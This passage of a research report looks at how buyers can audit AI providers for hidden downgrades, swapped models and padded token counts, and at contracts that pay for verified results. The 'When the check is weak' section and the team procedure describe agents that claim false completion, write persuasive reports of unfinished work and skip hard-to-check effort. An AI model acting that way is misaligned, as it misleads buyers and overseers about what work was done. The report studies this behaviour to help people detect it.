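SWAP works poorly when low effort is already good enough. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave equally good answers at both settings in 29 of 30 pairs, and GPT-6 Astra solved even the hardest puzzles of nearly every type at low effort. Auditing Claude Fable 5.2 would have cost more than $10. Zhang and colleagues point out that a downgrade would do little measurable harm on puzzles a model can solve at low effort, though it might matter more in writing or analysis, which a program can't easily score.

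Partial downgrades are also hard to detect. If a relay turns "max" into "high", the paid answer may still beat the low-effort one often enough to earn a certificate. The auditor can compare "max" directly with "high", but halving the paid answer's advantage over an even split roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. SWAP would also miss a provider that weakened every effort level while keeping them in the same order. Detecting that requires repeated tests over time. Because the puzzles take a single reply, a certificate doesn't show that an agent would finish a long task.

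### Proving which model ran

If a provider cooperates, an auditor can ask for proof that it ran the right model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks only a small random sample of requests. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it. With every answer, the provider also commits to the scores the model gave to possible next tokens, and stores them for a limited time.

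The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and asks for proofs after receiving the answers. For each request, the provider reruns the committed model at full numerical precision, making it follow the same choice of tokens. Verifiable computation, such as a calculation inside secure hardware, proves that the provider did this correctly. The auditor sees how far the original scores were from the recalculated ones, but not the model itself.

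Small differences are normal because computers round numbers. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.017% of steps in normal operation showed a large difference. The share rose to 1.7% when the researchers used less precise arithmetic, which takes less computing power, and to 11% when they substituted an 8-billion-parameter model. From a single request, they detected the less precise arithmetic only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model and questions, but detected a substituted model at least 42% of the time.

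Even a low detection rate is enough when the auditor checks many requests. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each proof has a 1% chance of detecting an altered answer. Each check then has a 0.1% chance of failing, so about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of at least one failure. To avoid accusing an honest provider because of one unusual result, Guo and colleagues suggest rejecting a provider only if at least 4 of 3,000 daily checks fail. That rule would catch this provider on about a third of days, and almost certainly within a month.

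The system slowed ordinary service by 1% or less. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer, but the provider makes very few of them. The provider has to publish the commitment, keep the records, produce the proofs and help set the thresholds, so a user can't impose the system on an unwilling provider. The false-alarm rate, below 1 in 100,000 requests, is an extrapolation from a few thousand requests.

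IMMACULATE covers substituted models, cheaper arithmetic and inflated token counts, though Guo and colleagues support the claim about token counts with a mathematical argument, not an experiment. IMMACULATE doesn't specifically check the effort setting, so a provider could run the right model at low effort and still pass, unless the proof also covered the setting the user requested.

### Detecting a substituted model from its answers

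An auditor can also look for a substituted model without the provider's help. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a test that relies on language models being bad at producing random numbers. One model may overuse certain digits, while another may switch between heads and tails too often. The auditor collects random strings from a trusted source of the claimed model and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to recognise each model's output. The auditor runs a small pilot to determine how many requests the test needs, then sends that many to the suspected service.

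IRIS can also detect a service that substitutes a cheaper model on only some requests. It counts "tells", which are answers that the genuine model would rarely give. If a fraction ε of requests goes to the substitute and a fraction *q* of its answers are tells, the auditor needs about ln(20)/(ε*q*) requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one tell. If 10% of requests go to the substitute and half of its answers are tells, that is about 60 requests. The auditor needs many more if the genuine model often gives similar answers.

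The researchers tested IRIS on simulated services built from real answers by 17 commercial and open models, with 30% of the answers replaced by another model's. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the substitution in an average of 85% of trials for the 218 pairs of models that were different enough to test. It wrongly flagged services that had no substitutions 1.7% of the time, and its estimates of the substituted share were typically within 4 percentage points of the true value. The other 54 pairs were too hard to distinguish, often because the models were closely related.

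The provider only has to answer ordinary requests, but the auditor needs a trusted source of the genuine model. Such a source is easier to find when checking a relay than when the model's developer is the only source. A difference between the provider's outputs and the genuine model's also doesn't prove fraud. In one comparison of companies that served the same open model, 14 of 15 pairs could be told apart because of differences in numerical precision or software.

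IRIS doesn't test reasoning effort. Its designers argue that a gateway charging by the token gains nothing extra from changing the effort level. Zhang, Zhang and Liu reply that relays use other pricing schemes and can falsify token counts.

### Auditing the token count

A provider could deliver the right answer and still overcharge for it by overstating the number of tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a provider could report "Morocco" as three tokens, "Mor", "oc" and "co", when the model produced it as one.

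*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* describes how a third party could detect this. The auditor uses the model's probabilities for each next token to estimate how many tokens it would normally use to write the text, then compares that estimate with the number billed. A single discrepancy may be due to chance, so the auditor combines discrepancies from multiple responses, much as SWAP combines wins and losses, and flags the provider when the combined evidence exceeds 20.

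In simulations with small open models, the method detected providers that added about one to three tokens per answer, using fewer than about 70 answers. The theoretical limit on false accusations was 5%, and no honest provider in the main tests crossed the threshold. The auditor can also use old bills, so a provider can't avoid detection by stopping the practice just before an audit.

The provider has to give the auditor access to the model's probabilities, unless the model is public. The method also needs the text itself, so it can't directly check reasoning that the provider hides. Guo and colleagues note that a provider that has to commit to its hidden tokens could still fill them with cheap text from another model. An accurate token count therefore wouldn't show that the reasoning was useful.

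### Honest changes and hidden causes

A drop in quality may have an innocent explanation. Zhang, Zhang and Liu tested Gemini 3 Flash on four dates with the same settings and type of puzzle, over a connection they trusted to follow the effort setting. Its accuracy at low effort ranged from 71% to 87%. An auditor who had saved the best result as a baseline might have accused an honest relay of a downgrade. A provider may also release a model that needs fewer tokens, fix a harness that repeated work, or introduce a bug.

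Repeated tests can show that something changed but not why. Running the same tasks through a subscription and the metered API can narrow down the cause by showing whether the problem affects only one of them, but it won't reveal the provider's reasons for the change. Providers might also recognise test traffic and treat it better than ordinary requests.

### A procedure for an ordinary team

A team that relies on agents doesn't need a research laboratory to catch a substantial decline. It could proceed as follows:

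1. Choose about 200 tasks from past work, list the requirements for each, and write tests that the agent can't see. Have a person review a sample of results that pass. Keep the tasks private.
2. Run each task three times, spread over several days. Record the model, harness version, effort setting, budget used, closing message and score. Ask the agent to end with "complete", "incomplete" or "blocked", so that false claims are easy to count.
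3. Calculate the share of requirements met, the false-finish rate and the unused budget. Continue a sample of the runs that stopped early, along with some finished ones for comparison, and measure the gain.
4. Repeat the same tasks every month and after any suspicious change. Decide in advance how large a decline would justify an investigation, and don't pick the worst day after seeing the results.
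5. Compare each task's average score with its earlier average. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for scores that aren't simply pass or fail. A computer randomly swaps the "before" and "after" labels within each task thousands of times, and counts how often chance alone produces a decline as large as the real one.
6. If the decline is real, rerun the tasks with the previous model, effort setting or harness version restored one at a time, if the provider still offers it. Send the provider examples of the failures, along with the versions and settings.
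7. If the team uses a relay, test the effort setting with paired requests and check the model against a trusted source.

If two single runs disagree on 15% of tasks, this plan has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 4.4 points. With only one run per task, the fall would have to be nearly 8 points to have the same chance of being detected. GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort cost an average of $1.24 per run on Sun and colleagues' coding tasks, and at that price each round of 600 runs would cost about $740. A smaller team could run each task once, but it would notice only large declines.

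## Which prices, contracts and checks would make full effort pay?

A team that notices a decline in quality can complain or switch providers, but only after receiving the worse work. A buyer with enough bargaining power could instead negotiate a price that makes full effort the provider's most profitable choice from the start.

### Paying for work that passes a check

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) first set out a pay-for-performance contract for text generation. The buyer wants the provider's best model but can't see which model ran, so the buyer scores each result with an automatic check, such as a set of tests for code, and pays according to the score. The buyer can pay nothing for bad work but can't fine the provider.

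Suppose the good model costs the provider $4 per task and its work passes the check 90% of the time. A cheap model costs $1 and passes 60% of the time. At a fixed price, the provider earns $3 more per task by using the cheap model. If the buyer instead pays *w* for a pass and nothing for a failure, the good model is at least as profitable when:

0.9*w* − 4 ≥ 0.6*w* − 1, so *w* ≥ 10

At $10 per pass, the provider earns $5 per task with either model, and the theory assumes it then uses the one the buyer prefers. The buyer expects to pay $9 per task for work that costs $4 to produce. If the buyer could fine the provider $5 for each failure, it would need to pay only $5 per pass, and its expected bill would fall to $4. Without fines, the contract makes sense for the buyer only if the good model's work is worth at least $8 more per task than the cheap model's, which the buyer could get for $1.

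Now suppose a more accurate check passes the cheap model only 20% of the time. A payment of $4.29 would make the provider prefer the good model, but the provider would earn $3.86 on average, less than its costs, and would turn the work down. The provider breaks even at a payment of about $4.44, so the buyer pays $4 per task on average. The more accurate check saves the buyer $5 per task, so it is worth using if it costs less than that.

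### The link to statistical tests

The buyer is in effect running a statistical test of whether the provider used the good model. Paying for the cheap model's work is a false positive, and refusing to pay for the good model's work is a false negative. Saig and colleagues proved that the lowest expected payment that works is:

*b*/(1 − FP/TP)

Here *b* is the most the provider could save by switching models, FP is the chance that the cheap model passes and TP is the chance that the good model passes. In the example, the formula gives 3/(1 − 0.6/0.9) = $9. A buyer who wants to limit the largest single payment, instead of the average, needs *b*/(1 − FP − FN), where FN is the chance that the good model fails. That gives 3/(1 − 0.6 − 0.1) = $10. The best contract therefore multiplies the result of the best statistical test by a sum of money. If the provider has several cheaper models, the test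 has to work against whichever is hardest to tell from the good one.

The buyer needs to know only an upper limit on *b*, not the provider's actual costs. But setting that limit cautiously high is expensive. If the buyer knows only that the saving is at most $4, it has to offer $13.33 for a pass and expects to pay $12.

Saig and colleagues used benchmark results to calculate contracts for three sizes of Llama model. On two sets of programming problems, the payment was about 15% higher when the provider's exact costs were unknown. The easier set needed a higher payment than the harder one because the small models' pass rates were closer to the large model's.

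The calculations also used 80 conversations that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. The contract with the lowest average payment, $4.82 per million tokens, paid only for the highest scores and could cost up to $12.20. A second contract averaged $5.48 but never cost more than $6.63. It paid nothing for poor answers, a base rate for most and extra for the best. A provider that dislikes risk might accept only the second contract. The electricity costs were rough estimates, and no provider worked under either contract.

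### Buying a second inspection

A detailed check, such as an expert review, can cost more than it saves. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that let the buyer see the result of a cheap check before deciding whether to pay for a more detailed one.

Suppose the basic check in the example is free, the sharper one costs $2, and their errors are independent. The buyer can run the sharper check only on work that passes the basic one, and pay only if the work passes both.

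| What the buyer inspects closely | Payment for a pass | Average payment | Average inspection cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10.00 | $9.00 | $0 | $9.00 |
| Every result | $4.44 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Results that pass the basic check | $4.94 | $4.00 | $1.80 | $5.80 |

Inspection can also cost as much as the buyer would gain from the good model. In one of the paper's examples, the good model produces $2 of value at a cost of $1, but checking which model ran costs another $1, so the buyer gains nothing.

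Saig and colleagues proved that a computer can find the best contract efficiently if the provider has only a few models to choose from, or if the two checks are independent and the buyer wants the most expensive model. In the second case, the buyer needs to pay for only one combination of check results, as in the example. With many models and related checks, finding the best contract is NP-hard, and so is finding one within any fixed factor of the best.

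In theory, the buyer can cut the cost of checking by inspecting jobs at random. It could use the sharper check on one job in ten, pay $44.44 if that job passes and pay nothing for the other nine. The average payment would still be $4 per job, but inspection would cost only $0.20 per job. With one inspection in a thousand jobs, inspection would cost a fifth of a cent per job, and the payment for a pass would be $4,444. The buyer can always save more by inspecting less and paying more for each pass, so the theory has no best contract. In practice, few providers would accept such a gamble, and they couldn't easily verify that the buyer was inspecting as often as promised. Saig and colleagues show that a best contract does exist if the buyer can't commit to a rate of inspection, or if an inspection can only lower the payment.

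The researchers tested deterministic contracts on two sets of benchmark data. In the first, three older OpenAI models answered 805 prompts. The cheap check was whether an answer had more than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it, but inspected short answers and paid $0.47 for those that beat the reference. The buyer's net gain was $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without a second check. These figures assume that an answer that beats the reference is worth $2, and that the provider doesn't change the length of its answers in response to the contract.

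The second set covered attempts to fix software bugs, and the buyer could run a small group of tests before a larger one. When tests were cheap, it was best to run the larger group only if the work passed every test in the small group. At a higher price, it was best to run the larger group only if the work failed every test in the small group, and at a still higher price, it was best not to run the larger group at all. The best combination was 3 tests followed by 17.

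### Letting the buyer leave at any time

Most buyers of AI services can cancel when they like, and *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* shows that this can remove a provider's incentive to use the good model under a contract that pays for each pass. Suppose the buyer keeps trying until one result passes and then leaves. The provider gets one payment with either model, so it prefers the one with the lower cost per pass. With the basic check, the cost is $4/0.9 = $4.44 for the good model and $1/0.6 = $1.67 for the cheap one. A larger payment doesn't help, because the provider would receive it either way. A sharper check helps, because the cheap model then costs $1/0.2 = $5 per pass.

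Paying for each success favours the better model only if its success rate is higher by a larger factor than its cost. On a small coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.36 times as much, so this scheme would have favoured Sonnet.

In the paper's solution, the buyer makes a single payment on leaving if the whole record of passes and failures is at least as likely to have come from the good model as from the cheap one. The good model passes the basic check 90% of the time and the cheap one 60%, so a pass is 1.5 times as likely from the good model and a failure is four times as likely from the cheap one. A provider with one failure therefore needs at least four passes to get paid, since 1.5³ is less than 4 and 1.5⁴ is more.

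The main theorem shows that, among contracts that work whatever rule the buyer uses for leaving, this one has the smallest maximum payment. That payment is the extra cost of using the good model divided by the total variation distance between the two models' records, calculated for the leaving rule that gives the largest result. The distance is 0 if the two models would produce the same records and 1 if their records would never match. For one task, the payment is $3/0.3 = $10, as before. If the buyer may leave after one or two tasks, it rises to $6/0.45 = $13.33. If the check can't distinguish the models, the distance is 0 and no payment is large enough.

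Under this strict rule, an honest provider would lose its payment 10% of the time if the buyer left after one task. The buyer can cap this risk with a more lenient rule, but then has to offer a larger payment.

Another version of the contract requires only a promised level of quality, so the buyer doesn't need to know how often each model passes. The buyer collects evidence that the work has fallen below that level, much as the SWAP audit does for effort, and withholds payment if the evidence score exceeds 20. A provider that keeps its promise has at most a 5% chance of losing its payment, no matter when the buyer leaves.

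The researchers also calculated a contract to make a provider prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than every other Claude model on the leaderboard they used. But in their simulations, a contract designed to rule out one cheap model didn't always rule out another that was both worse and more expensive. They also assume the client can negotiate its own terms, which an ordinary subscriber can't do.

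### Charging by the character

Under metered pricing, a provider can also earn more by overstating its token count, which the user can't check. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the bill is a sum of charges for individual tokens, the provider has a motive to misreport them unless the price depends on the characters in the text, which users can count themselves.

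A provider that switched from charging per token to charging per character would keep its average profit margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At four characters per token, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. The margin would vary from answer to answer. In a test with a small Llama model, a provider with an average margin of 20% made a profit on 92.4% of its answers. The losses came from text with few characters per token, which was often in languages other than English.

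Requiring providers to disclose how the model chose its tokens would make false counts harder to hide. But Artola Velasco and colleagues found that providers would still have a motive to misreport and that doing so could still be profitable.

Charging by the character doesn't ensure quality either. The provider earns more from a wordy answer, and in the example it still saves $3 per task by having the cheap model write an answer of the same length. The user also can't count the characters in hidden reasoning, which can make up a large part of an agent's bill.

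### Outcome-based pricing in practice

Some companies already charge for results, mostly in customer service. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products priced this way, up from 18% six months earlier. OpenAI has begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

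The difficulty is deciding what counts as a result. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) sets out the terms for Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. Intercom charges $0.99 if the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the second case an "assumed resolution", which includes customers who give up in frustration, unless Fin detects this and passes them to a person. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge.

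Suppose that out of 100 conversations, Fin solves the problem in 40, the customer gives up silently in 20, and the customer asks for a person in 40. Intercom charges for the 60 in which the customer doesn't ask for a person, a total of $59.40, or about $1.49 per solved problem. If Fin did more work and solved the 20 silent cases too, Intercom would earn nothing extra.

An Intercom customer reported a worse ratio in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on the company's forum (bosbeest, 2025). Fin had taken part in 40 conversations in four weeks, and Intercom's system marked 16 as resolved. By the customer's count, Fin hadn't solved 9 of those 16. If Intercom charged for all 16, each of the 7 real solutions cost $2.26.

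The customer believed that Intercom no longer charged when a staff member had to reply after Fin, because the company had said so at an event that month. Intercom replied that the announcement was a mistake and that it charged unless the person seeking help had asked for more. bosbeest pointed out that the promise had been on a huge slide next to the chief product officer.

Intercom has since widened what it charges for. Intercom says an "outcome" now also includes a handoff to a person, if the business has set Fin up to end a procedure that way. The business may want exactly this, but the number of outcomes no longer measures how many problems the agent solved.

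In April 2026, HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, replaced its charge of $1 per conversation with $0.50 per resolved conversation. It said its agent resolved 65% of conversations, so the bill for 100 conversations would fall from $100 to $32.50. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, only a request from the visitor can prevent an answered conversation from counting as resolved, so a staff member taking over doesn't prevent the charge. The status becomes final 72 hours after the visitor's last message, and later complaints don't change it.

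Under Zendesk's stricter rule, in effect since May 2026, a conversation counts against a customer's allowance only if the person seeking help stays silent for 72 hours and a language model then judges that the agent solved the problem. Zendesk (2026) also began showing customers which conversations it had counted, so they can review a sample. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar judge. Both approaches are better than relying on silence alone, but the seller runs the judge and benefits when it approves a conversation.

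Even if successes are counted perfectly, the seller has reason to make a full effort only if the price reflects what success is worth to the buyer. Suppose another search would cost the seller $0.05. At $0.99 per success, the search is profitable only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. If the buyer has to pay a person $6 to handle each failed case, the buyer would want the search even for a gain of 1 point. The seller therefore makes more money by giving up early on hard cases. The incentive to make an effort is even weaker if the price is below cost. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom initially expected each resolution by its agent Fin to cost $1.21, a loss of $0.22 at a price of $0.99, though Fin later became profitable.

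Most buyers don't seem to want this pricing yet. *The Digital Payroll* (2026), by Activant, an investment firm that has backed a billing company, cites a survey in which 7% favoured it and 37% favoured a mix of subscription and usage charges. Buyers like predictable bills, and the two sides can disagree about what counts as success. Activant also reports an objection from Parloa, which makes AI agents, that if an agent halves the time it spends on each case, the seller keeps the saving. This is harmless if the agent has cut only wasted effort, but if it has cut necessary work and the buyer's customer leaves without complaining, the buyer pays full price for incomplete work.

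### When the check is weak

If a buyer pays a provider for passing a check, the provider has an incentive to pass it, which may not require finishing the work. In the async conversion, a buyer who paid once the existing tests passed would have paid in full for unfinished work.

Many tasks have no good tests, so a language model has to judge the result. Suppose the good model finishes 90% of tasks and the cheap one finishes 60%. The judge accepts all finished work and some of the unfinished work. The second row of the table is realistic, since most judges in Barres and colleagues' workday experiment missed a similar share of failed runs.

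| Unfinished work the judge accepts | Good model passes | Cheap model passes | Payment needed | Expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | $10 | $9 |
| 70% | 97% | 88% | $33.33 | $32.33 |
| 90% | 99% | 96% | $100 | $99 |
| 70% from the good model, 95% from the cheap one | 97% | 98% | None works | – |

In the last row, the cheap model passes more often than the good one because it writes more persuasive reports about its unfinished work. Raising the payment then makes the cheap model even more attractive to the provider.

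Low payments can also stop working if the cheap model improves slightly. With the sharper check and a payment of $4.44, the provider only breaks even on the good model. If the cheap model's pass rate rises from 20% to above 22.5%, switching to it becomes profitable. A buyer would need to pay somewhat more than the minimum and remeasure the pass rates whenever the provider releases a new model. Keeping the tests hidden also helps, because the provider then can't tune a cheap model to pass them.

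Some work is only partly easy to check. In a research report, a reviewer can quickly confirm that each source exists and supports the claim, but finding out whether the agent missed an important explanation may require repeating the research. If the buyer pays only for what is easy to check, the provider has a reason to move effort away from the rest, the kind of work Greenblatt's agents already tended to skip. A fixed fee with occasional expert reviews may work better for such reports, if the buyer would switch providers after a bad review.

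### Disclosing effort settings and changes to them

These contracts are expensive because the buyer can't see what the provider did. If the buyer in the first example could verify that the good model had run, it could pay $4 and save $5 per task. Similarly, a buyer that could verify the effort setting could pay directly for high effort. Verification would have to come from the proofs and audits described earlier, because a provider that wanted to cheat could also misreport the setting.

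Plain disclosure is more useful when the provider isn't hiding anything, as when a company changes a default for everyone. But some users missed the notice of Claude Code's lower default, and OpenAI's notice of ChatGPT's shorter thinking time came weeks late and gave no figures. A better notice would reach users before the change and give the old and new settings, the products and plans affected, and the effect on how often agents leave work unfinished. Each run's log could also record the model and effort setting, so users could connect a bad result with a change.

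The name of a setting isn't enough, because its meaning can change, as happened by mistake with ChatGPT's Extended thinking. A provider could also retrain a model to do less at "high" without changing any disclosed setting.

Disclosure doesn't change what the provider earns from reduced effort, so it works only if users can respond. Individuals can raise the effort setting, if their plan allows it, or cancel. A business could negotiate a contract that fixes the model version and effort setting, requires notice of any change, and lets the business leave without penalty if the success rate on an agreed set of private tasks falls by more than a set limit. That limit would have to be large enough to measure. With 200 tasks run three times each, a limit of 5 percentage points would be workable, but a limit of 1 point would lead to unresolvable disputes.
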